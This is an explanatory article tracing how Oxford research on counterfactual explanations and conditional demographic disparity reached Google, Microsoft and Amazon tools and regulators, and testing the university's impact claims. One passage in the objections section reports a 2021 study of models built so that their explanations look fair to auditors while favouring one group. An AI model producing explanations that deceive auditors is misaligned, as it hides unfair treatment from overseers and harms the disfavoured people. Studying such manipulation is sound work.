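# How Sandra Wachter's Oxford research reached industry tools, regulators and courts

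## The researchers, their papers and their public role

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell study how European law applies to decisions that computers make about people. Wachter is a lawyer, Mittelstadt an ethicist and Russell a specialist in machine learning, the branch of computing in which a program learns its rules from data. Together they proposed two methods meant to connect the law with the technology. The first, the counterfactual explanation, shows a rejected applicant the smallest change to their data that would have led to a different result. The second, conditional demographic disparity (CDD), is a statistic that helps detect possible discrimination against a group.

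Wachter studied law at the University of Vienna and also studied at Oxford. She has worked at the Austrian Ministry of Health, the Royal Academy of Engineering and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's notice for her November 2026 seminar, *Optimising for happiness in EU technology policy to repay public subsidies*. She is now a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the university, and holds a second chair at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. Mittelstadt is Professor of Data Ethics and Policy at the Oxford Internet Institute. Russell worked at the University of Surrey while the three wrote their joint papers and has since moved to the Oxford Internet Institute.

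*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), the first joint paper by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, gives an idea of what each discipline brought. It begins with philosophical work on knowledge and belief, then works out how to compute counterfactuals and tries the method on law-school and diabetes data. A long legal part compares the result with European data protection law. Each part falls within one author's field, though all three put their names to the whole paper.

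### Automated decisions and discrimination in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, is the European Union's main law on personal data. A few of its provisions concern automated decisions, which a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement and which have legal or similarly significant effects. For example, a bank's program might turn down a loan application before any employee has looked at it.

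Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, but it must then let the person request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Articles 13 to 15 add a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but is not binding by itself. In *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), the legal scholars Selbst and Powles trace most of the early dispute over a right to explanation to the absence of those words from Article 22.

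Anyone can follow an old-fashioned credit scorecard, which adds points for income and subtracts them for missed payments. A modern machine-learning model is harder to explain because it may combine millions of variables in ways that its own developers struggle to put into words. Researchers call such a model a black box because they can see the data that go in and the result that comes out but cannot make sense of how the model gets from one to the other. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that companies also have reasons not to explain their models, since they want to protect trade secrets and fear that applicants will learn to game the system.

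A separate body of EU law forbids discrimination, mainly through four directives that member states turn into national law. Its coverage is uneven. The rules on race and ethnicity apply to welfare, education, goods and services as well as work, while those on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation apply only to work.

Direct discrimination is worse treatment because of a protected characteristic, such as refusing to promote women. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) gives the example of an employer who hires only people taller than 1.80 metres. The rule doesn't mention sex, but it excludes far more women than men.

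A claimant must first establish prima facie discrimination, which means evidence strong enough that the accused party has to justify its conduct. The claimant has to show a harm, that it falls significantly on a protected group, and that it is out of proportion to what others in a similar situation experience. This is easy with the height rule, because everyone knows the rule and statistics on height exist. A person rejected by an algorithm usually knows neither the rule nor who else applied, and may never suspect discrimination. Wachter and colleagues therefore want standard statistics to partly replace the intuition that claimants used to rely on.

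### The papers

The series began with *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, which Wachter and Mittelstadt wrote with the philosopher Luciano Floridi. They argued that the GDPR contains only a narrower "right to be informed" about how a system works in general. They dated the manuscript 28 December 2016 and posted it online on 24 January 2017, and *International Data Privacy Law* published it later that year.

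The paper on counterfactual explanations circulated in 2017 and appeared in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology* in 2018. Its stock example is a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

In 2019 Wachter and Mittelstadt turned to inferences, which are details, such as ethnicity, that companies deduce about people without asking them. *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* challenged the long-held view that the law protects inferences as fully as other personal data, according to *Increasing Transparency and Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, a University of Oxford submission to a national research assessment.

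*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* followed in 2020. The three researchers found that European judges weigh discrimination case by case, so no single formula can decide it for them. The researchers proposed conditional demographic disparity (CDD) as a common first measurement for judges, regulators, companies and claimants.

### Press coverage and public comment

Journalists had made explanation a public issue before Wachter published on it. In 2016 two other researchers, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, presented a short workshop paper claiming that the GDPR creates a right to explanation. Selbst and Powles call it one of two "explosive papers out of Oxford" and list some of the coverage. The news site Fusion ran a story on 5 July 2016, and WIRED followed six days later with a headline about a "huge clash with Europe".

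Officials also took up the idea. In their paper on the right to explanation, Wachter and colleagues found it in publications by the Information Commissioner's Office (the UK's data protection regulator), the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and a committee of the European Parliament. Oxford later named the first two among the bodies that Wachter's work had influenced.

That account describes the 2016 story as a "persistent rumour" that the GDPR would ban every machine-learning system unable to explain its logic fully. Wachter and colleagues put it more mildly at the time, writing that people were claiming a right to explanation and expected it to disrupt industries that depend on data. The two versions are similar because, as Selbst and Powles observe, if the law demands an explanation that a technology cannot give, nobody can use that technology without changing or breaking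 the law.

The *Guardian* covered the reply by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi on 27 January 2017, three days after it went online, in a report on experts' calls for an AI watchdog. Selbst and Powles thought that the two Oxford papers had an immediate and bad influence on the public debate, and that the second was an overreaction to the first.

Wachter has since become a regular source for journalists. The *Financial Times*, WIRED and *Nature* have all published profiles of her, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI. The Oxford Internet Institute's press list *How public opinion is turning against AI* (2026) gives typical examples of this work: in July 2026 Wachter commented in the *Financial Times* on biased language models, and Russell commented for openDemocracy on the role of American technology firms in medical decisions. Mittelstadt is also a regular source. In October 2023 Rishi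 Sunak, then prime minister, said that Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet understand. Mittelstadt called that view of the science "overly bleak" in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023).

In 2026 their public comment shifted from single decisions to the AI industry as a whole. In *Rethinking EU AI policy*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) called the public "in all but name a shareholder of AI companies", because it pays through tax breaks, land, electricity, data and weaker regulation. They want governments to subsidise only companies that predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and to hold them to those predictions. Wachter made the same case for trade readers in Computer Weekly's *The public deserves socially beneficial technology in return for its AI investment*, adding that she was less sure than a decade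 ago that AI would improve people's lives. In *AI's existential crisis*, a comment published on the university's website on 20 October 2026, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) discussed AI companies' warnings that their own technology poses existential risks. They argued that the public funds and fuels that technology and should demand more than promises of economic growth.

A press profile or quotation shows that an editor thought a researcher worth hearing. It may well help the researcher get invited to testify before a parliamentary committee, but it isn't evidence that an official read the article, let alone that anyone redrafted a rule because of it.

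### The university's own account

The University of Oxford makes the fullest claim that the research changed policy and business, in an impact case study for the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national research assessment. British universities submit these case studies to show what their research has achieved outside academia. Oxford submitted the one on Wachter under the subject of law in the 2021 round, and it covers March 2017 to December 2020. It lists only Wachter as staff because the form asks for staff of the submitting unit, so joint work often appears there as hers alone.

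The University of Oxford claims that the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, closed loopholes in the GDPR that Wachter had identified. It also counts more than 30 reports, by bodies such as the Royal Society and the Council of Europe, that cite her research on the right to explanation. It claims that companies including Google, IBM, Accenture and Vodafone South Africa put counterfactual explanations into their products, and that Amazon added CDD to SageMaker, its machine-learning service, in December 2020, the last month of the period. It ends with the much larger claim that Wachter's work "is now affecting millions of people in all sectors".

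Oxford wrote this case study and has a stake in the result, but the study lists documents that anyone can check. Oxford states that Wachter testified before a House of Lords committee on 31 October 2017 and that the Lords "subsequently" put forward amendments to the Data Protection Bill, four of which directly address her evidence. The list of amendments it cites is dated 24 October, a week before she testified, so her testimony cannot have prompted them. Peers could have drawn on her paper, which had been online since January.

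The University of Oxford lists the funders of the research as the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC, a public body), the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, the Luminate Group, the AI Fund of the Miami Foundation and DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google owns. It gives no amount, date or project for DeepMind's funding.

The papers have funding notes of their own, and DeepMind appears in none of the three below.

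| Paper | Funders in its opening note |
|---|---|
| Right to explanation (2017) | Alan Turing Institute; PETRAS, an EPSRC project; Oxford's John Fell Fund |
| Counterfactual explanations (2017) | Alan Turing Institute, under an EPSRC grant |
| Why fairness cannot be automated (2020) | British Academy; Omidyar Group; Miami Foundation; EPSRC, through the Alan Turing Institute |

Google's DeepMind has funded some of Wachter's research, and Google is also Oxford's leading example of a business that adopted her work. These notes contain no evidence that DeepMind paid for either method.

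### Four grades of evidence

Oxford says Wachter's work "informed" one document, "heavily influenced" another and "inspired" parts of a third. It is hard to say what would disprove any of these claims, and four narrower grades of influence are easier to test.

1. Cited: a report, guideline or manual mentions the work, perhaps in a footnote or a reading list. Its writers knew of the research, whether or not it altered a line of their text.
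2. Credited as a source: the people who wrote the document or built the tool state that they took an idea from the work.
3. Implemented: the method itself runs in a product or procedure that people can use. The software or its manual settles the matter.
4. Followed by a change in law or practice: after the work appeared, a legislature, court, regulator or company changed what it requires or does, in the direction that the researchers had urged.

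A claim can meet a later grade without meeting an earlier one. For example, a company can implement a method without crediting anyone, and a regulator can tighten its guidance for its own reasons. The fourth grade shows only the order of events, so a claim of cause needs further evidence, such as a statement by the people who made the change. The Lords' amendments do not meet the fourth grade because, by Oxford's own account, Parliament later dropped them. Implementing a tool that can produce counterfactual explanations does not prove that any bank has given one to a customer.

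## Counterfactual explanations in software toolkits

Google's What-If Tool and DiCE, a library by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Colorado, both produce what their makers call counterfactuals. Oxford counts the What-If Tool among the main effects of Wachter's research. Whether either program uses the 2017 paper's method depends on how it calculates the counterfactuals.

### How the method works

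Developers train a model by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs match known examples. Wachter and colleagues turn this round. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the person's data until the output matches the result that the person wanted. If $x$ is the person's real data, $x'$ the altered data, $f$ the model, $y'$ the desired output and $d$ a measure of distance, they look for the $x'$ that solves

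$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,(f(x')-y')^2+d(x,x')$$

The squared term measures the gap between the model's output for the altered data and the desired output. The distance term keeps the altered data close to the real data. The number λ sets how heavily the gap counts. When λ is small, leaving the data alone gives the lowest total even though the output is not the desired one, so the program raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough.

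This kind of search can get stuck on an answer that is better than nearby ones but isn't the best overall. The researchers therefore run the search from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

The distance has to put pounds, years and exam marks on one scale. The paper's preferred version divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median gap between people's values and the middle value in the data, and adds up the results:

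$$d(x,x')=\sum_k \frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A given change therefore counts for more in a feature that varies little between people. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which makes the explanation shorter.

A lender might calculate a score as income/100 − debt/50, with both in thousands of pounds, and approve anyone who scores at least 0.3. An applicant with an income of £40,000 and a debt of £10,000 scores 0.2 and gets no loan. Either an income of £50,000 or a debt of £5,000 would have been enough.

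Suppose the deviation is £10,000 for income and £2,500 for debt. Raising income by £10,000 is a distance of 1, while cutting debt by £5,000 is a distance of 2. Doing half of each comes to 1.5, so the method recommends raising income. With λ at 1, it would recommend no change, because the penalty for missing the target is only 0.01. With λ at 1,000, it recommends an income of £49,500, and at 10,000, £49,950.

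If the deviation is instead 10 for both, cutting the debt is a distance of only 0.5, so the method now recommends that. The lender's rule and the applicant are the same, and the advice is different only because other people's debts vary more.

### The experiments on law students and diabetes

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school admission test (LSAT) score. They asked what would have to change for the model to predict exactly the average grade, which they coded as 0.

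In early runs, the search used straight-line distance without scaling and tended to change the GPA, because GPAs span a much smaller range than test scores. Scaling by the median absolute deviation (MAD) fixed this, and the GPA did not change for any of the five students in the final results. The early runs also set race, which the data code as 0 or 1, to values such as 2.02. The researchers fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer answer.

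| Predicted grade | GPA | LSAT | Race in the data | Change that gives an average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 3.1 | 39.0 | White | LSAT of 34.0 |
| 0.54 | 3.7 | 48.0 | White | LSAT of 32.4 |
| −0.77 | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black | LSAT of 33.5, and white |
| −0.83 | 2.4 | 28.5 | Black | LSAT of 35.8, and white |
| −0.57 | 2.7 | 18.3 | White | LSAT of 34.9 |

According to the counterfactual explanations, the two black students would have to be white to get a different prediction. This is useless as advice, but it shows that the model's prediction depends on race, which a student could use to contest a decision. However, the researchers do not recommend looking for discrimination this way, because they think large-scale statistics are likely to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions.

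In the other experiment, a similar network estimated the risk of diabetes for women of Pima heritage from eight variables, including age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The researchers searched for changes to these variables that would give each woman a risk score of 0.5, and limited the search to the range of values seen in the training data. The paper prints the results for three of the women. The search changed the insulin level for two of them, and both the insulin level and the glucose concentration for the third.

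### Earlier work

David Martens and Foster Provost had published a related method for documents. They removed words from a web page until a classifier stopped labelling it as adult content. A timeline of the field by BigInsight (2021), a Norwegian research centre, dates their paper to March 2014, before the "pivotal" one by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell. Wachter and colleagues discuss the method as the closest earlier work in machine learning, but object that it cannot easily handle continuous quantities such as income, or even the addition of words.

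They also acknowledged a debt to research on adversarial perturbations, tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, and called one such perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". That research supplied efficient search techniques. It also showed that an altered image can be misclassified because it lies slightly outside the space of real images, so a counterfactual has to be possible as well as close to the original. For images, they thought more research was needed before anyone could rely on counterfactuals as explanations.

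What the 2017 paper added was a general recipe for data about people, and an argument for giving the results to the people concerned.

### Google's What-If Tool

Google launched the What-If Tool in September 2018. It lets people examine a model without writing code, according to Google Research's *The What-If Tool*. A user can pick one person in a dataset, edit that person's details and see how the model's prediction changes. The user can also ask for the nearest counterfactual, which is the most similar person in the dataset for whom the model makes a different prediction.

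The What-If Tool finds counterfactuals by searching the existing data. In *The What-If Tool*, Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) phrase the question as "Who is the person most similar to person X who got a loan?" To measure similarity on a numerical feature, the tool divides the difference between two people's values by the feature's standard deviation. For categories, such as occupation, it counts a match as 0 and a mismatch as the probability that any two people in the data share a value. It then adds up the differences, or combines them as a straight-line distance if the user prefers.

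This resembles the distance in the 2017 paper, but without a desired output to approach, a λ or a new data point. The applicant with £40,000 and a debt of £10,000 might see a successful borrower with £53,000 and a debt of £9,000, if that was the closest one on file. This borrower is a real person, which is an advantage over a calculated answer, but the comparison overstates what the applicant would have needed.

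Wexler and colleagues demonstrate the tool on census data with a neural network that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person predicted to earn less than that, the most similar person predicted to earn more was slightly younger, worked longer hours and had capital gains of $0 instead of $3,411. Yet raising the first person's capital gains to $20,000 also flipped the prediction, moving the score from 0.336 to 0.991. The network had learned to associate small capital gains with low incomes, but not large gains or none at all. That pattern is useful for a developer to know, but it would confuse someone looking for advice.

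Oxford states that Google "acknowledges that the tool is directly underpinned by Wachter's research" and that the tool lets ordinary consumers understand black-box decisions, but the documents it cites support much less. Wexler and colleagues credit Wachter with the term "counterfactual examples" and warn that Judea Pearl, a leading theorist of causation, uses "counterfactual" differently. PAIR, the Google team behind the tool, lists the 2017 paper as further reading in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but the tool does not include the paper's calculation.

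Wexler and colleagues first had journalists and activists in mind as users, but found that people needed a trained model and a dataset to get started. Their users ended up being students, data scientists, product managers and others with some machine learning experience, rather than consumers. In one of their case studies, a researcher at a large technology company noticed that changing a certain feature never affected the predictions, and traced this to a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model in live use.

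The University of Oxford also claims that Google built counterfactual explanations into its cloud services, which made them available to tens of thousands of businesses. Google Cloud's *Introducing the What-If Tool for Cloud AI Platform models* describes the same feature, a switch that shows the most similar existing data point with a different prediction. As evidence of use, Oxford quotes the broadcaster Sky, which praised the tool for helping its data scientists build and explain models. Oxford gives no example of a customer who received a counterfactual.

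Google has largely stopped developing the What-If Tool. In November 2022 a developer told a user on the tool's forum (Google Groups, *What-If Tool*) that there were no plans to add new features of the kind requested. The latest version of the tool's plugin for TensorBoard, another Google program, is 1.8.1, which dates from January 2022 according to PyPI (2022), the public index of Python software. TensorBoard's developers have since described the plugin as "unsupported" and now redirect users to a newer Google product, the Learning Interpretability Tool. The old code is still available.

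### DiCE and Microsoft's Azure

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, is much closer to the 2017 method. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) argue in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that the counterfactuals in a useful set should be feasible for the person and differ from one another. Mothilal and Sharma worked at Microsoft Research India, and Tan at the University of Colorado Boulder.

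Their program looks for several counterfactuals, $c_1$ to $c_k$, at once. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives the objective as

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\ldots,c_k}\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i),y)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\ldots,c_k)$$

Like the two terms in the 2017 objective, the first two terms bring the output close to the desired result and keep the altered data close to the real data. The last term, which is new, rewards a set of counterfactuals that differ from each other, so that our loan applicant would hear about both the income and the debt. Wachter and colleagues had already recommended offering several diverse counterfactuals, but they relied on random starting points to find them. Russell published a more systematic search in 2019, and *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual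 Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) cites it alongside the joint paper.

The objective above requires a model whose output changes smoothly with its input. For other models, DiCE can sample changes at random, improve candidates with a genetic algorithm, or search the training data for suitable examples, as the What-If Tool does. In InterpretML's *Quick introduction to generating counterfactual explanations using DiCE*, the random method takes about half a second to produce two counterfactuals for one model, while the method for smooth models takes 93 seconds to produce four for another.

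That guide also contains a clear example of bad advice. Its model predicts a low income for a married woman of 29 who finished high school and has a blue-collar job in the private sector. DiCE returns two ways to get a high-income prediction. In both, she moves to a government job. She also earns an associate degree in one and becomes single in the other.

A developer can prevent the second suggestion by listing the features that may vary, and can also limit each feature to a range. These settings can still allow changes a person can't make. InterpretML's guide gives the example of age: 20 is a valid value, but a 22-year-old can't become 20. According to the guide, a future release will support constraints that rule out such changes.

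DiCE is still in use. Its latest version, 0.12, came out on 13 July 2025, and pepy.tech lists more than three million total downloads of the *dice-ml* package, including about 33,500 in the last 30 days. These figures include downloads by automated software tests, so the number of users must be smaller.

Microsoft also offers counterfactuals in the Responsible AI dashboard of Azure, its cloud service, using DiCE, an extended form of the method. Microsoft's *Counterfactuals analysis and what-if* describes them as a way to understand and debug a model by finding the changes to a data point that would flip the model's decision. As with Google, the intended user is the person who builds the model.

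### IBM, Accenture, Vodafone and Flock

The University of Oxford gives far less detail about the other companies on its list of adopters. For Vodafone South Africa, it names the product, a set of payment plans called "Just 4U", and lists a senior manager, identified only by job title, who could corroborate the claim. For IBM, Accenture and the drone insurer Flock, it gives no product, document or contact, so an outsider has nothing to check.

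Another reason to doubt the IBM case is that the company's own researchers published a related technique, the contrastive explanation method (CEM), in 2018. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) distinguishes CEM, which describes the conditions needed to keep a prediction as it is, from DiCE, which describes the smallest change that would produce a different one. If Oxford had CEM in mind, IBM developed a related method rather than adopting Wachter's.

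Oxford overstates the case when it calls Wachter's work "the only practical means" of explaining automated decisions in a way that people can understand. US credit laws have long required lenders to give rejected applicants the principal reasons for a decision.

### Objections and replies

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) group counterfactuals with those American notices because both highlight some features and withhold others. They grant that such explanations work for a model of any complexity and don't require a company to disclose the model, but find them "far more complex and subjective than they appear". The explanations are useful only if, for example, the recommended change corresponds to an action a person can take, the spread of the training data is a fair way to compare different features,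 and the model stays the same over time.

The loan example shows why the comparison of features matters. Whether the method suggested changing income or debt depended entirely on how much other people's incomes and debts vary, which has little to do with whether this applicant would find it easier to earn £10,000 more or to pay off £5,000. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of distance measure open and suggest giving people several counterfactuals. That is sensible, but someone, usually the lender, still has to decide which ones to show.

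Barocas and colleagues also point out that the advice assumes a model in which each further change in the recommended direction improves the result. Google's census model didn't behave this way, because moderate capital gains made its prediction less favourable and large ones made it more favourable. With such a model, a person who follows the advice halfway could end up further from approval than before.

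Another objection concerns cause and effect. The method changes one input and holds the others fixed, but in real life changing one usually changes others. Suppose a lender's model also counts years with the same employer. Our applicant finds a job that pays £50,000, as advised, but the lender still refuses the loan because the new job has reset that count to zero.

Wachter and colleagues accept that they treat the variables as independent. They reply that accurate causal models are hard to build and even harder to explain to the public, and that counterfactuals are useful without them, for instance in helping people find errors in their data. The reply is convincing for finding errors, because an applicant whose income was recorded wrongly needs to know only that income mattered. It is much weaker for advice about the future, which was one of the paper's three aims. Wachter and colleagues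 are careful to say only that a person could "possibly" get the desired result by following the advice.

Companies could also abuse the method. In 2021 Dylan Slack and colleagues trained models whose counterfactuals looked equally demanding for different groups of people, so that an auditor would think the models fair. After a slight change to their data, however, members of a favoured group received a much easier route to approval. Offering several counterfactuals doesn't solve this, because they all come from the same manipulated model. An auditor would have to test how the explanations respond to small changes in the data.

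It is also unclear how much counterfactuals help the people they were meant for. The 2017 experiments showed that a computer can produce short, readable statements, and Google's studies followed people who build or analyse models. Neither tested whether rejected applicants understood a decision better, contested it successfully or got the loan next time. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) still recommends DiCE for finance and healthcare because its suggestions balance closeness, diversity and feasibility. A patient or borrower could receive suggestions with all three properties and be no better off.

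## Conditional demographic disparity in Amazon SageMaker Clarify

Conditional demographic disparity (CDD), the statistic from *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, compares many decisions to show whether a system puts a whole group at a disadvantage, whereas a counterfactual explains one decision about one person. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built CDD into SageMaker Clarify, its tool for finding bias in data and models.

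### Why judges decide, and what a statistic can add

EU law sets no figure at which a disparity becomes illegal. Judges settle each case by asking whom the rule affects, which group it disadvantages, whom to compare that group with, how serious the harm is and what evidence to admit. The answers vary with the country and its history of inequality. A company that programmed one set of answers into its software would be making these choices itself, and Wachter and colleagues argue that only courts and regulators have the democratic legitimacy to do so.

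The researchers see this flexibility as a strength of the law, but it leaves developers without a standard to test against. They therefore want to standardise the evidence and let judges decide each case.

Wachter and colleagues start from a comparison that the EU's Court of Justice recommended in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), which looks at both the people who meet a requirement and those who don't. They call this the Court's "gold standard" and complain that the Court has often looked only at the people who lose out. Some judgments imply a test that the researchers call negative dominance, under which a protected group has to make up more than half of the disadvantaged people.

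That test works acceptably for women, who are about half the population, but badly for minorities. The paper's example is an employer who refuses to hire men with beards. About 37% of British men have facial hair and about 0.8% of people in England and Wales are practising Sikhs, so Sikhs make up only about 2% of the men the rule excludes. The employer therefore passes the test even if the rule excludes every Sikh. A company could also defend itself by splitting the women it rejected into ethnic groups, none of which would be a majority.

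Demographic disparity avoids both problems because it compares a group's share of the rejected people with its share of the accepted. Sikhs are 2% of the excluded men and none of the men who are not excluded, which counts as a disparity however small the group is. CDD repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as having similar grades. The researchers want automated systems to produce these figures routinely, to give companies an "early warning system" and both sides in court the same evidence. They say that CDD cannot establish whether a disparity is illegal or justified.

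### Two departments and Simpson's paradox

AWS's *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)* explains the calculation with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. Women were 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the accepted ones, a demographic disparity of 0.46 − 0.32 = 0.14. If $n(0)$ and $n(1)$ are the numbers of people rejected and accepted, and $n_d(0)$ and $n_d(1)$ are the numbers from the disadvantaged group $d$, the formula is

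$$DD_d=\frac{n_d(0)}{n(0)}-\frac{n_d(1)}{n(1)}$$

A positive result means that the group has more than its share of the rejections, but the cause remains unknown. Suppose a university has two departments with 100 applicants each. Department A has 20 female applicants and accepts 60% of each sex. Department B has 80 female applicants and accepts 20% of each sex.

| Department | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women rejected | Men rejected | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of rejected |
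|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 48 | 8 | 32 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 28 | 52 | 72 | 48 | 35% | 60% |

The overall disparity is 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, which looks worse than Berkeley's, yet both departments treat women and men identically. Women do badly overall because most applied to the department that rejects most people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in combined data can disappear or reverse when the data is split into groups.

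CDD deals with the paradox by calculating the disparity $DD_i$ within each subgroup and averaging the results, with each subgroup weighted by its number of people $n_i$:

$$CDD=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i n_i\,DD_i$$

Here both departments have a disparity of 0, so CDD is also 0. In the Berkeley data, conditioning on department changes the sign of the disparity. Across the six departments whose figures the paper reprints, women make up a weighted average of 42% of accepted applicants and 40% of rejected ones, which gives a CDD of about −0.02. Nearly all of this comes from one department, which accepted 82% of its 108 women and 62% of its 825 men.

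### An older measure with a new name

In its April 2021 press release, *AI modelling tool developed by Oxford academics incorporated into Amazon anti-bias software*, the Oxford Internet Institute calls conditional demographic disparity (CDD) a "new test" created by its academics. But their paper, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, credits the measure to Faisal Kamiran, Indrė Žliobaitė and Toon Calders, who in 2013 separated discrimination that a legitimate factor can explain from discrimination that it can't, and called the idea conditional non-discrimination. In her course text *Group Fairness Metrics*, the computer scientist Hilde Weerts also credits them, though she calls the measure conditional demographic parity.

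Wachter and colleagues traced the approach back to the statisticians who analysed the Berkeley data in 1975. Wachter's team named the measure "conditional demographic disparity" and argued that it fits European law. Their version reports the size of the disparity, rather than a pass or fail as Kamiran's does, so that a judge can weigh the disparity against a company's justification.

### When the average hides a disparity

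The paper first defines CDD as a series of tests. $D_R$ is the group's share of the rejected people with attributes $R$, and $A_R$ is its share of the accepted people with those attributes. There is a disparity if $D_R > A_R$ for at least one choice of $R$, such as a single department.

An average can hide disparities within individual departments. Suppose two departments each have 50 women and 50 men apply, and each accepts half of its applicants. The first accepts 20 women and 30 men, so women are 60% of its rejected applicants and 40% of its accepted ones, a disparity of +0.20. The second accepts 30 women and 20 men, a disparity of −0.20. Amazon's formula averages the two and returns 0, although each department favours one sex and the second department's acceptances don't help the women rejected by the first.

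This weakness was already present in the paper by Wachter and colleagues, which recommends a weighted average as a summary because anyone who tests enough subgroups will find a disparity in some of them by chance. Two of the six Berkeley departments have small disparities against women, of 0.03 and 0.04, and would fail the strict test. If there is convincing reason to suspect bias against a particular group before anyone looks at the numbers, the paper says an auditor should test that group separately. A Clarify customer who reads only the average could miss bias against that group.

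The score also depends on the group's size. Suppose a company rejects every member of a protected group and half of everyone else. If the group makes up half of the applicants, it accounts for two-thirds of the rejections and none of the acceptances, a disparity of 0.67. If it makes up a tenth, the disparity is 0.18. The researchers rejected negative dominance because it gives small minorities less protection, and a single threshold for CDD would partly recreate that problem.

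### The documentation and the code

AWS defines the disparity within a subgroup as

$$DD_i=\frac{n_i(0)}{n(0)}-\frac{n_i(1)}{n(1)}$$

Read literally, this formula gives a department's share of all rejections minus its share of all acceptances. For department A in the two-department example, the result is 40/120 − 60/80 = −0.42, but the correct value is 0. The formula omits the protected group, so the result would be the same for men and women.

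Clarify's open-source code does the calculation correctly, so the mistake is only in the documentation. For each subgroup, the function in *src/smclarify/bias/metrics/common.py* subtracts the protected group's share of accepted people from its share of rejected people. It then averages the differences, weighted by subgroup size.

If a department accepts nobody, Clarify's code sets women's share of the accepted applicants to 0. A department that rejects all of its 80 women and 20 men therefore scores 0.80, even though it treated everyone alike. Adding it to departments A and B would raise CDD from 0 to 0.27. Smaller subgroups are more likely to have no acceptances, so they will trigger this problem more often.

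AIF360, another open-source fairness toolkit, also has a function called conditional demographic disparity, but it calculates something different. Its formula averages the disparities of the protected groups themselves, with no subgroups such as departments. When there are equal numbers of women and men, their disparities always cancel out, so the function would return 0 for a company that rejected every woman and accepted every man.

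### How Amazon adopted the measure

Swami Sivasubramanian, then vice-president of Amazon AI, presented Clarify at the company's 2020 re:Invent conference, according to Computing's *AWS' new tool is designed to mitigate AI bias*. The Oxford Internet Institute announced on 19 December 2020 that the tool included conditional demographic disparity (CDD).

Amazon confirms the connection, so the evidence of influence is much better than for Google's What-If Tool. The AWS page on CDD refers readers to the paper and recommends the metric for exploring discrimination under EU and UK law. Amazon Science's *How a paper by three Oxford academics influenced AWS bias and explainability software* says that the research inspired the metric. Sanjiv Das, a finance professor who worked on the team that developed Clarify, found the paper while reviewing the literature, according to the article. He calls CDD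 his favourite metric in the product.

Russell later worked for Amazon, though neither Amazon nor Oxford gives his start date. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release of April 2021 still places him at Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute, while the undated Amazon Science article describes him as "now an Amazon senior applied scientist". He left AWS for his Oxford post on 1 September 2023, according to the university's notice *Associate Professor of AI, Government and Policy appointed* (2023). Das's account does not suggest that Russell brought the metric with him, but in the article Amazon is praising its own employee's work.

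Some later accounts exaggerate the metric's place in the product. Britain's Academy of Social Sciences says Amazon's tool uses CDD as its "baseline" for testing fairness. In *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics*, AWS lists CDD as one of eleven metrics for trained models and warns that no model can satisfy all the underlying ideas of fairness at once. CDD is also the only one of the eleven that requires the customer to name a column of data for forming subgroups.

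There is little evidence of how many people used conditional demographic disparity (CDD) in Clarify. By March 2025, developers had starred (bookmarked) AWS's public code repository, *smclarify*, 70 times and copied it 39 times. Customers could run Clarify through Amazon's cloud without visiting the repository, so these figures may understate its use. They also don't show whether anyone changed a model because of CDD. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* repeats Amazon's description of demographic disparity, with a disclaimer that the OECD has not vetted the entry.

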